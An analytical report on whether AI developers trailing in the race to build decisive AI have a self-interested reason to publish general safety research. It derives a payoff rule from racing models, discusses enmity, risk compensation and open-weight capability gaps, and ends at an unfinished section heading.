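# Why AI developers unlikely to win the race might still publish general safety research

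## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what their designers intend and preventing them from causing serious harm. Universities and non-profit institutes do some of it, and companies competing to build the most capable AI do much of the rest. Each of these companies can keep a new safety method to itself, share it with a few rivals, or publish it.

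An AI company that expects to lose the race still has a selfish reason to care about the quality of the front-runner's safety work. If the first very powerful AI system turns out to be unsafe, the harm may reach far beyond the firm that built it, and safety features in a rival's unfinished system will not help. The company could publish safety research for the front-runner to use, but that research takes staff and computing power that could have gone into catching up. Every rival could also use the published work, and the front-runner would benefit without having contributed to it. The question is whether the company's selfish reason is strong enough to justify giving the research away.

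This question is narrower than whether openness in AI is good for the world. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, addresses the wider question and expressly leaves out the "tactical advantages or disadvantages" that openness might bring to particular AI groups. This report is about those effects. Much of Bostrom's analysis still applies, since a losing company shares the world's interest in avoiding a disaster.

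### Developers and their research

The *leader* is the developer most likely to build the decisive AI system first. A system is *decisive* if it is so powerful that its safety largely settles how things go for everyone. A *trailing developer* has some chance of building that system first but expects a rival to do so. The *winner* is whichever developer does build it first, which may be a trailing developer rather than the leader. A trailing developer could therefore hurt its own chance of winning by helping its rivals, whereas a company with no chance would lose nothing in the race by doing so.

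*General safety research* means theory, methods and tests for making AI safe that work on systems other than the author's own. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models from different companies on the same hacking tasks. It found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on the narrower tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Any developer could use such tasks to find out whether a new model needs extra safeguards before release.

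Other safety work fits only one design. Bostrom considers a control mechanism that engineers can invent or install only after the rest of the AI system is highly developed. A rival with a differently built system would get little from that mechanism. Much real work falls in between. For example, a team might train a small classifier to detect deception from one model's internal signals. The classifier would be useless on a different model, whose internal signals mean other things, but the method used to train it may work well there.

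*Team-internal safety work* is safety research that only the team that did it can see, use or check. The term describes who has access to the research, while "general" describes where the research would work, so a company can keep a method internal that would have helped everybody, or publish a detailed account of a safeguard that nobody else has a use for. The puzzle concerns general research that a company could have kept internal.

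### Why published safety research is close to a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use does not use it up and nobody can keep others from using it. An unencrypted radio broadcast is an example. A safety method has the first property even before it is published. Bostrom describes software and knowledge about algorithms as non-rival goods, meaning that many people can use them at once, and notes that extra users cost very little. Publishing the method in a paper gives it the second property, because the developer can no longer choose who reads the paper.

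"Close to" is the right qualification, though, because copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, as Bostrom points out. Its originator may therefore have a period of exclusive use even without secrecy. Krakovna (2016) notes in *Clopen AI* that machine learning researchers often struggle to reproduce a neural network result from the paper alone, because so much depends on the tuning of training settings and on differences between computing set-ups. A rival therefore needs skilled people and hardware to use a published method. The leader probably has both, which helps if the publisher is worried about the leader's system.

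Public goods are prone to free riding, in which people enjoy a good but leave others to provide it. Bostrom applies the term "public good" to safety itself as well as to basic ideas, and the two uses differ. A published safety method is a public good because anyone may apply it. Safety itself is a public good more directly, since everyone benefits if the winner's system causes no disaster, including people who never read a safety paper. The trailing developer develops the method because it wants that outcome, but the method helps only if the winner uses it.

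### Secrecy, private sharing and publication

A developer that has a general safety method has three options. *Secrecy* means keeping the method within the team. *Private sharing* means giving it to selected rivals, perhaps with conditions. *Publication* means making it available for anyone to read.

Discussions of openness most easily overlook the option of private sharing. A privately shared method is what economists call a club good, meaning that many can use it at once but somebody controls who has access. Bostrom notes that some actors might aim disclosures about AI capabilities at audiences they consider constructive, and a developer could do the same with safety methods. The method would then reach the leader without also reaching every competitor further behind. However, the sender has to guess correctly who will win, and the recipient has to be willing to talk.

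Letting outsiders test a model is different from publishing safety research. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic let AISI, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, test its Claude Fable 5.2 model before release. Those testers can find faults in Anthropic's system, but their access does not by itself give any competitor a method for making its own system safer.

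Publishing a method also cannot be undone, while a company that keeps it secret today can still publish it next year.

### What a developer might be open about

"Openness" covers several largely unrelated practices. Bostrom separates openness about science, source code and data from openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and treats each as a matter of degree. Krakovna distinguishes technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals and timelines, and argues for judging each item separately. She suggests that a developer could even divide a single program, releasing the code that defines an AI system's goals while withholding the code that makes it good at achieving them.

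For a trailing developer, four kinds of disclosure need separate treatment.

The question is about *safety methods*. Bostrom considers openness about them "unambiguously good" as long as it does not spill over too much into other forms of openness.

*Capability methods* make AI more powerful. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A company that published a better technique would directly help its competitors. Bostrom's main worry about open science and code is that they narrow the gaps between competitors, so that no one can slow down for safety without falling behind.

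*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model. In autumn 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral released those of Large 4, as PYMNTS reported in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Such releases help outside researchers run safety experiments, but the weights do not include methods for making other developers' systems safe.

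*The state of one's progress* is a fourth kind of information a developer can publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's AI agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI gave a public-interest reason for disclosing this, which was that AI companies should have to report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Competitors learn roughly how fast OpenAI is moving, but they don't learn a safety technique.

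Companies combine these practices in different ways, so a reputation for openness is weak evidence that a company follows any particular one. For example, a trailing company that releases its model weights may keep its safety methods secret.

### Who trails in late 2026

Companies seldom announce that they expect to lose, so outsiders have to judge from released models. The order at the top changes quickly. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, with 58 points, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead, and in November Anthropic took it back with Claude Fable 5.2, at 65 points, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By 20 November OpenAI had moved into second place with GPT-6.2 Astra, according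 to Artificial Analysis (2026). One month's scores are too little evidence to call any of these three companies a trailing developer. A smaller company that wanted to share a safety method privately with the eventual winner would have had trouble that autumn telling which company that would be.

The clearer candidates are companies several months behind. Many of them release their weights, so the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how far back they are. (It is only rough: some trailing companies keep their weights closed, and leading companies release open models too.)

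In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall at four months. For each day of the year, its researchers took the best open-weight model, found the most recent date on which the best model overall had not been significantly better, and then averaged the delays. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap was six months. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated three months.

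*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures, based on scores compared on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest open-weight model from the United States, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day even when nobody releases anything. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

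These estimates probably understate how far behind the trailing companies are. Epoch's reasons are that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its authors admit that their data are imperfect. The gap between open and closed models also grew from 3 points to 12 when the October revision of the Artificial Analysis index raised the share of tests with private questions or held-out answers to 60%.

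The answer also depends on the skill. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" but objects to expressing the gap as a single number. Estimates of hacking ability partly support his objection. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer delay than Epoch's general figure. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

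*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) suggests that the gap may widen to as much as nine months for Chinese companies, citing tighter American rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. This is a projection in the trade press and deserves less weight than the measurements. Still, a delay of three to nine months fits the definition of a trailing developer fairly well. A company that far behind should expect to lose, though a setback for the leader or a lucky discovery could change the result. Nobody has a reliable way to convert these delays into a probability of winning.

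The question covers only organisations that are trying to build the decisive system. The *International AI Safety Report* also has contributors from outside this group, including researchers at Oxford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the non-profit Apollo Research. A university group has no place in the race to protect, and publishing is a normal part of its job, so we would learn little from a large number of academic safety papers about what trailing companies find worthwhile.

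A developer here is any organisation trying to build AI, whatever its legal form. In October 2013, Holden Karnofsky asked the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) whether it should concentrate on building its own safe AI "rather than putting out public goods". In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that general results would be much use to an arbitrary project that had not worked with safety in mind from the beginning.

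## When publishing pays for a developer that expects to lose

Yudkowsky doubted that another project could make much use of a general safety result. A trailing developer deciding whether to publish has to estimate how useful the result would be to a rival, how likely it is to lose anyway, how much it would mind the rival winning, and how much publishing would reduce its remaining chance of winning. The calculation below is this report's own illustration of how to combine these estimates. It assumes that rivals don't respond by speeding up, cutting corners or publishing something in return.

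### What the developer stands to gain or lose

The payoffs come from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a paper about how far teams will cut safety to win a race to build the first very powerful AI. Only the winner's precautions affect whether there is a disaster. A team's *safety level* is the probability that its system, if it comes first, causes no disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

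If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards that rival. At e = 0, the team does not care who wins as long as the winner's system is safe, and at e = 1, it regards a rival's safe win as being as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of e = 0.4, where the team regards a rival's safe win as 40% as bad as a disaster. They suggest that a loser might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because the advantage of being first may be modest, or because the disaster may threaten a wider economy that the loser cares about.

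The word "enmity" is slightly misleading, because a company can have a high e without disliking anybody, for example if it loses a lot of money when a competitor wins.

A developer's enmity can also be read as the highest probability of disaster it would accept in order to win, when the alternative is a certain, safe win by its rival. A developer with an enmity of 0.5 would accept a 50% chance that its own system causes a catastrophe rather than let the rival win safely. The worked examples below use this value, which already represents a fierce desire to win.

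### Deriving the rule

Suppose a developer has a general safety method that it could publish. Let p be its chance of winning, s₁ its own safety level and s₂ its rival's. If it keeps the method secret, its expected payoff is

p·s₁ + (1 − p)(1 − e)·s₂

The first term is the chance that the developer wins safely, an outcome worth 1 to the developer. The second term is the chance that the rival wins safely, multiplied by what that outcome is worth to the developer.

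Publication raises the rival's safety level by δ. It may also lower the developer's own chance of winning by d, perhaps because of *capability spillover*, meaning that the safety research also helps rivals make their AI more powerful. Finally, the developer pays a cost c for writing up and checking the work, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Its own safety level stays the same, since it has the method either way. Its expected payoff becomes

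(p − d)·s₁ + (1 − p + d)(1 − e)(s₂ + δ) − c

Subtracting the payoff from secrecy leaves

(1 − p + d)(1 − e)δ − d[s₁ − (1 − e)s₂] − c

and the developer should publish if this is positive, which means if

**(1 − p + d)(1 − e)δ > d[s₁ − (1 − e)s₂] + c**

The left side is the *safety gain*, which is the chance that the rival wins after publication, times the value of a safe rival win, times the improvement in the rival's safety. The right side is the *competitive loss* plus the cost. The square bracket compares what the developer can expect if it wins with what it can expect if the rival wins, and d is the probability that shifts from the developer winning to the rival winning.

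Two details matter when applying the rule. δ is the improvement that would not have happened otherwise, so it is close to zero if another company is about to publish the same method. And if there are several rivals, s₂ and δ have to be averages weighted by each rival's chance of winning. A great improvement at a company that nobody expects to win adds almost nothing. (Enmity may also differ between rivals, as Armstrong and colleagues note, and then each rival needs its own e.)

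### A trailing developer and a leader compared

The table applies the rule to four cases, all with e = 0.5, s₁ = 0.8, s₂ = 0.6, δ = 0.05 and c = 0. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Case | p | d | Safety gain | Competitive loss | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing developer | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Trailing developer that gives up its whole chance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | Break-even |
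| Leader | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | No |
| Leader with little to lose by publishing | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 | Yes |

Publishing raises the developer's expected payoff from 0.325 to 0.344 in the ordinary trailing case, but lowers it from 0.60 to 0.5625 for the leader that loses ten percentage points.

The trailing developer gives up a larger share of its chance than the leader does, a fifth against a sixth. It still comes out ahead, partly because its rival is much more likely to be the one whose safety matters (96% against 50%), but mainly because a fifth of a small chance is very little. The chance a developer loses, d, can never exceed the chance it has, p, so a developer with a 5% chance of winning risks at most five percentage points, however much its paper helps the competition.

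Take the extreme case, in which publishing destroys the developer's whole chance. Setting d = p and c = 0 turns the rule into

δ > p[s₁/(1 − e) − s₂]

For the trailing developer this comes to 0.05, so it should publish if the method would raise the rival's safety level from 0.6 to above 0.65. For the leader it comes to 0.6, but the rival's safety level can rise by at most 0.4, so even a perfect safety method would not justify giving up the leader's entire chance of winning.

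The last row of the table shows that expecting to win is not by itself a reason for secrecy. With these numbers, a leader should publish whenever doing so lowers its chance of winning by less than about two percentage points. But a leader has more reason than a trailing developer to sort its safety work carefully and withhold the parts that would help others catch up.

These payoffs are private, whereas Bostrom's favourable view of openness about safety concerns the world's interest, which here doesn't depend on who wins. In the ordinary trailing case, publication raises the total chance of avoiding disaster from 61% to 65.6%. When the leader gives up ten points, the total still rises, from 72% to 72.5%, but the leader is worse off, so it would keep the method secret.

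### How high is enmity likely to be?

With the other numbers unchanged, the trailing developer should publish if its enmity is below about 0.85. At e = 0.9, the safety gain falls to 0.0048 and the competitive loss rises to 0.0074. Publishing is therefore worthwhile even with quite a lot of rivalry, but not if the developer believes losing is nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

Some people do talk about losing in those terms, especially when the competitors are countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. But tolerating that risk doesn't imply an enmity near 1, which would mean accepting almost certain disaster to prevent a rival's safe win. Somebody who would accept at most a 20% risk of disaster to prevent that win has an enmity of 0.2.

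The payoffs in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about competing states, help show what high enmity would require. Roussel and colleagues set a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and disaster at −C. They allow C to be larger than 1, since the collapse of civilisation could be far worse than winning is good. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C converts their scale into the one used here, and enmity becomes W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1), enmity is 0.5 when disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 0.1 when disaster is nine times as bad. It gets close to 1 only if disaster is hardly worse than losing.

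Losing may be worse than getting nothing. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, allows for this by making a loss as bad as a win is good, because the winner uses its AI to take things from the loser. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a ratio the author mentions, enmity on the scale used here is still only 0.2. A commenter argues that a victorious rival is unlikely to wipe the loser out and may share many of its values, but adds that a winner's political enemies could fare very badly in the short term, which would matter to the leaders making the decision.

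The analysis so far counts the harm a disaster would do to people. A company that considers only its shareholders might reason differently, because their stake cannot fall below zero. If a rival's win would bankrupt the company anyway, the shareholders would lose no more in a disaster, so e is 1. Its executives and researchers would presumably still prefer losing their jobs to dying. A company's enmity may therefore depend on whether the people who run it consider their own lives as well as the shareholders' losses.

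Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1 for teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's win, though they set this case aside. The safety gain is then negative, and such a developer would want its rival's system to be less safe.

The competitive loss can also be negative. If a developer has an enmity of 0.2 and a safety level of 0.4, and its rival has a safety level of 0.6, the developer's expected payoff is 0.4 if it wins and 0.48 if the rival wins. It would therefore benefit from a lower chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds a similar result in races between states, where the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided the competitors are only moderately adversarial.

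Companies can also lower enmity deliberately. Bova and colleagues analyse an agreement under which the winner donates a share of its profits to good causes. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the winner gives away half its profits, and every company regards money spent on those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. By their formula, effective enmity falls to about 0.31. In the trailing developer's case, the agreement would raise the ratio of safety gain to competitive loss from 4.8 to about 8.5. The agreement is meant to stop companies from cutting corners, but it would also make publishing more attractive.

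### A rival that ignores the work

If the rival never uses the method, δ and the safety gain are both zero, and the trailing developer in the table would lose 0.005 by publishing. The worst case is a rival that uses the capability spillover from a paper and ignores the safety part.

But the required improvement is small. With an enmity of 0.5 and a loss of one percentage point, publishing is worthwhile if it raises the rival's safety level by a little over one percentage point. Because the rule is linear in δ, a developer that is unsure whether the rival will adopt the method can use the average δ. If adoption would raise the rival's safety level by five points, the chance of adoption needs to be above about 21%. That chance depends heavily on whether the publisher has prepared the method for use on other developers' systems.

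Yudkowsky's doubt matters here. A trailing developer with almost no chance of winning has little to lose by publishing, but it still needs some reason to think its work will change the winner's system. Without one, even a modest cost c makes publishing a waste of effort.

### Misjudging one's own chances

The rule uses the developer's own estimate of p, and companies that raise money by promising to win may not estimate it realistically. Even an honest estimate is hard to make. Armstrong and colleagues observe that AI teams know their own resources fairly well but do not know how hard AI is to build or which approaches are likely to succeed.

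Suppose the trailing developer has a 5% chance of winning but believes it has a 30% chance. If it also believes that publishing would lower its chance by one percentage point, the mistake does no harm, because the safety gain (about 0.018) still exceeds the loss (0.005). But it is more natural to think of publishing as reducing one's chance by a fraction. If the developer expects to lose a fifth of its supposed 30%, it will set d at 0.06, calculate a gain of 0.019 and a loss of 0.03, and keep the method secret. With the correct figures, the gain is nearly five times the loss.

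In this example, a developer that expects publishing to reduce its chance of winning by a fifth should publish if it puts that chance below about 21%. Applying this rule doesn't require a precise forecast. A developer that is fairly sure its chance is between 2% and 15% should publish wherever in that range the true figure lies, but if its chance could plausibly be either 10% or 40%, the answer depends on which is closer to the truth.

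### Companies that keep earning in second place

AI companies sell products during the race as well as competing for the single prize considered so far, and the second-best company may continue to do good business after it has lost. A commenter on *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post about safety in AI races, argues that even a company that is not first to market can capture a lot of value.

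Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that earn continuing profits as they develop AI. Each firm earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α and β are positive constants, so its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The ratio of the follower's profit to the leader's is exp(−(α + β)G), where G is the gap between their capabilities. This ratio shrinks as the gap grows, but it never reaches zero.

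For a firm that cares only about money, this share corresponds to 1 − e, though only loosely, because their game has no finishing line and the firms can change places. For the trailing developer, publishing pays if second place is worth more than about 15% as much as first. A company that expects to stay close behind could easily meet that condition, but one that expects to fall far behind might not, even though it has the smallest chance of winning and so the least to lose in the race itself.

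Continuing profits also give a company more to protect. A safety method that makes a product more reliable may attract customers, and giving it away could reduce revenue long before anybody builds the decisive system. This loss belongs in c and, unlike d, can exceed p, because even a company with no hope of winning the race can have a valuable business that depends on keeping the method to itself. In the first row of the table, publishing is worthwhile as long as c stays below 0.019, but that limit would be lower for a company that puts little weight on the remote danger of a disaster.

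Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study firms that make an intermediate breakthrough on the way to an innovation and can disclose or conceal it. They find that excessive rewards for winning can discourage disclosure. These breakthroughs speed up the final innovation, so the result concerns what this report calls capability methods, but it fits the rule because a larger prize for coming first raises both e and the competitive loss.

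*Publish or Perish*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, points out that a firm losing a patent race can publish its findings to stop a competitor from getting the patent, and so make the competitor's victory worth less. A trailing AI developer that publishes safety research has a friendlier motive, because it wants its rival's victory, if it comes, to turn out well.

### Disasters that hurt only the winner

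The calculation depends on the disaster harming the loser too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same assumption about misaligned AI, describing the catastrophe as borne by "winner and loser alike". Many failures are narrower. A company might leak its customers' data or lose a ruinous lawsuit without harming its competitors.

To allow for this, let h be the trailing developer's payoff when the rival wins and its system fails. The safety gain becomes

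(1 − p + d)(1 − e − h)δ

When h = 0, this is the original formula. If the developer would be as well off after the rival's failure as after its success, then h = 1 − e and the gain disappears. If the failure removes a competitor and sends its customers elsewhere, h is larger still, and helping the rival to be safe is against the developer's interest. A trailing developer therefore has the most reason to share methods that protect against the largest and least containable dangers, and much less reason to share methods that only protect a rival from embarrassment.

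Some limited accidents hurt everyone, such as Bova and colleagues' example of a disaster that leads to a complete ban on the technology. A company that expects a rival's accident to bring heavy regulation to the whole industry has a low h, even if the accident physically harms nobody outside the rival.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a game in which a player's unsafe choices endanger only that player. In each round, paired participants chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The setback could strike only a player who won or tied. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*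 (2026), in which language models play the same game, a company that finishes behind keeps what it earned during the race but gets no share of the prize. Such a player would gain nothing from making its opponent safer.

Participants who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often. The evidence for this is not strong, because it comes from an unplanned exploratory analysis. The effect of position after two Safe choices was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the fullest model. Participants also had no way to help the other player. Still, the result suggests that a trailing developer may think first about catching up.

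Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety level. Roussel and colleagues point out that the loser might still build its own system, which would change the probability of losing control. If a late system can also cause a disaster, publishing helps a developer even when it wins, because the systems built after its own will be safer. The rule leaves out this benefit, and to that extent it understates the case for publishing.

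### Publishing safety research while taking risks oneself

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* contains a close relative of the publication rule. Its authors also consider two players, give disaster a payoff of 0 and make a rival's safe win worth less than one's own. They ask when a player should move its own resources from safety to capabilities, and they do not discuss publication. For small changes, their answer is that it should do so if

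(relative fall in its own safety level) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < 1 − (1 − e)s₂/s₁

They call the right side the relative expected loss if the other player wins. It equals the term in square brackets in the publication rule, divided by s₁. With the numbers in the table, it is 0.625, so a 1% increase in a player's chance of winning would justify a fall of up to 0.625% in its safety level.

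These changes are relative, so they affect trailing developers and leaders differently. For a developer with a 5% chance of winning, a tenth of a percentage point is a 2% increase. To get it, that developer would accept a drop in its own safety level from 80% to about 79%. For a leader with a 60% chance, the same tenth of a point is an increase of only a sixth of one percent, and the leader would accept almost no extra risk to get it. The trailing developer would accept more risk because its own system probably won't win.

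A developer with a small chance p of winning gives up little by publishing, and for the same reason it has little to lose by gambling. It could sensibly publish excellent safety research for the leader's benefit while cutting corners on its own system, and an outsider who noticed it doing one would be wrong to infer that it wasn't doing the other.

The post also gives an example in which a player with no enmity faces a reckless rival. A commenter corrected an error in its solution, and the correction was accepted in a reply. In the corrected version, the player can raise its chance of winning steadily to one half by becoming as reckless as the rival, and it should start moving resources towards capabilities if its chance is below one quarter. A trailing developer that distrusts the leader may therefore have the option of trying to overtake it instead of helping it. The two plans compete for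 resources if the developer would have to do the safety research specially for the leader. If the research already exists, publishing it takes few of the people and little of the computing power that overtaking would need.

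## How competitors respond to published safety research

The publication rule treats δ, the improvement in the rival's safety level, as fixed. But a rival that receives a new safety method can drop some of its existing precautions and use the time saved to go faster. This is *risk compensation*, using a gain in safety to speed up or take other risks, so that total risk falls by less than expected. For example, a driver might fit better brakes and then drive faster. Other trailing developers may respond too, by leaving the publishing to somebody else.

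### Precautions in a race that teams run once

The publication rule uses payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues, who also model how teams choose their precautions. Each of n teams has a capability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so taking more precautions slows it by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins. When μ is large, differences in capability matter much more than differences in safety level.

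Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth e·s to the team, the difference between a safe win of its own and a safe win by a rival. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and that win is now less safe, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

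s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

Armstrong and colleagues solve two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everybody knows everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
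| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. When skill matters enough, this effect outweighs the danger added by extra teams. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

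Publishing safety research might reduce risk indirectly by lowering enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects. If sharing lowered the enmity between two teams from 1 to 0.8, the risk in the first column would fall from 50% to 37.5%. But they offer no evidence that sharing has this effect, and one safety paper seems unlikely to reduce enmity much between companies that compete for the same customers.

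### Knowing a rival's capability

The paper's most surprising result, also in the table, is that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, even their own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the parameters. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capabilities. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, knowing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous (42% against 33%).

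When every team knows the others' capabilities, close races are the dangerous ones. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of its only rival and enmity is 0.5. The leader can keep its safety level at 0.6 and still win. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3. Winning that way would be worth less than 0.3 to the rival, while losing to the leader is worth 0.3, so it stays behind. If the gap were only 0.1, the leader would have to cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead.

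*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Two states compete, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win but can still lose. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that any lead wins for certain.

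When Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck in their model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. For the parameters they plot, the order switches at a decisiveness of m = 6. Competitors that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. In a less decisive race, close competitors gain little by cutting corners, so the first effect is stronger. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignorance with the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States believed it was far behind and rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

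Fudenberg and Koh find a different benefit of transparency because the firms in their model can react to each other over time. If two firms have both slowed down, each can watch the other for cheating. If a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a delay, it can secretly build a lead before its rival responds, so in some cases restraint is possible only if the delay is short enough. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so this kind of monitoring would not help them.

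These results all concern information about how far along a competitor is, not the publication of safety methods. A paper on how to test a model for deception may reveal very little about its developer's progress. So the finding that ignorance is safest is a reason for caution about announcing capabilities, but it should not count against publishing safety research.

### Adding a published method to the model

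Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a safety method that every team receives, but it is easy to add one to their model. Suppose somebody publishes a method that adds 0.1 to every team's safety level without slowing any team down. The five teams with an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities have a safety level of 0.4 before publication. Afterwards, each team weighs the same gain and loss, but its safety level is now its own precautions plus 0.1. The gain and loss still balance at a total safety level of μ/(en) = 0.4, so every team cuts its own precautions to 0.3 to go faster, and the risk of disaster stays at 60%.

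The same thing happens in the two cases where teams know something about capabilities. This is because adding the same amount to every team's safety level is equivalent to adding it to every team's capability, and only differences in score matter. The exception is a race so competitive that teams would otherwise have a safety level below 0.1. They can't cut their own precautions below zero, so the method guarantees them a safety level of at least 0.1.

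A method that removes a fixed share of the remaining risk has an even worse effect. If it removes a fifth, each unit of a team's own precautions prevents only 80% as much risk as before but slows the team just as much. The five teams therefore cut their precautions from 0.4 to 0.15, and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 68%.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, teams can trade any precaution for speed at a constant rate, and they adjust fully to what everyone else does. A real company that halves a security review will not finish training proportionally sooner, and laws, customers and its own staff may stop it from cutting the review at all. But a publisher should still expect competitors to trade some precautions for speed, particularly if the published method replaces slow and expensive ones.

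Another option for the trailing team is to use its method to overtake the leader. In the earlier race, the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 0.5 and everyone knows the capabilities. The table shows what happens in that race if the trailing team invents the method that adds 0.1.

| The method | Winner | Winner's safety level | Trailing team's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | Leader | 0.6 | 0.3 |
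| Is secret, and the leader does not suspect it | Trailing team | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Is secret, but the leader knows the trailing team has it | Leader | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Is public | Leader | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the trailing team has a method the leader doesn't suspect, it can cut its own precautions to just under 0.3, win, and still have a total safety level of almost 0.4. This is better for the trailing team than publishing, although the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 60%. If the leader knows about the method but cannot use it, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.4 to stay ahead, and the trailing team would have done better to publish.

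The publication rule counts this as a loss in the chance of winning, d, which here is the trailing team's whole chance. The example is extreme because the higher score always wins, but it shows that a safety method can have competitive value even if it does nothing to make AI more capable. A team that has the method can take fewer of the precautions that slow the team down.

### Rivals that can stop and wait

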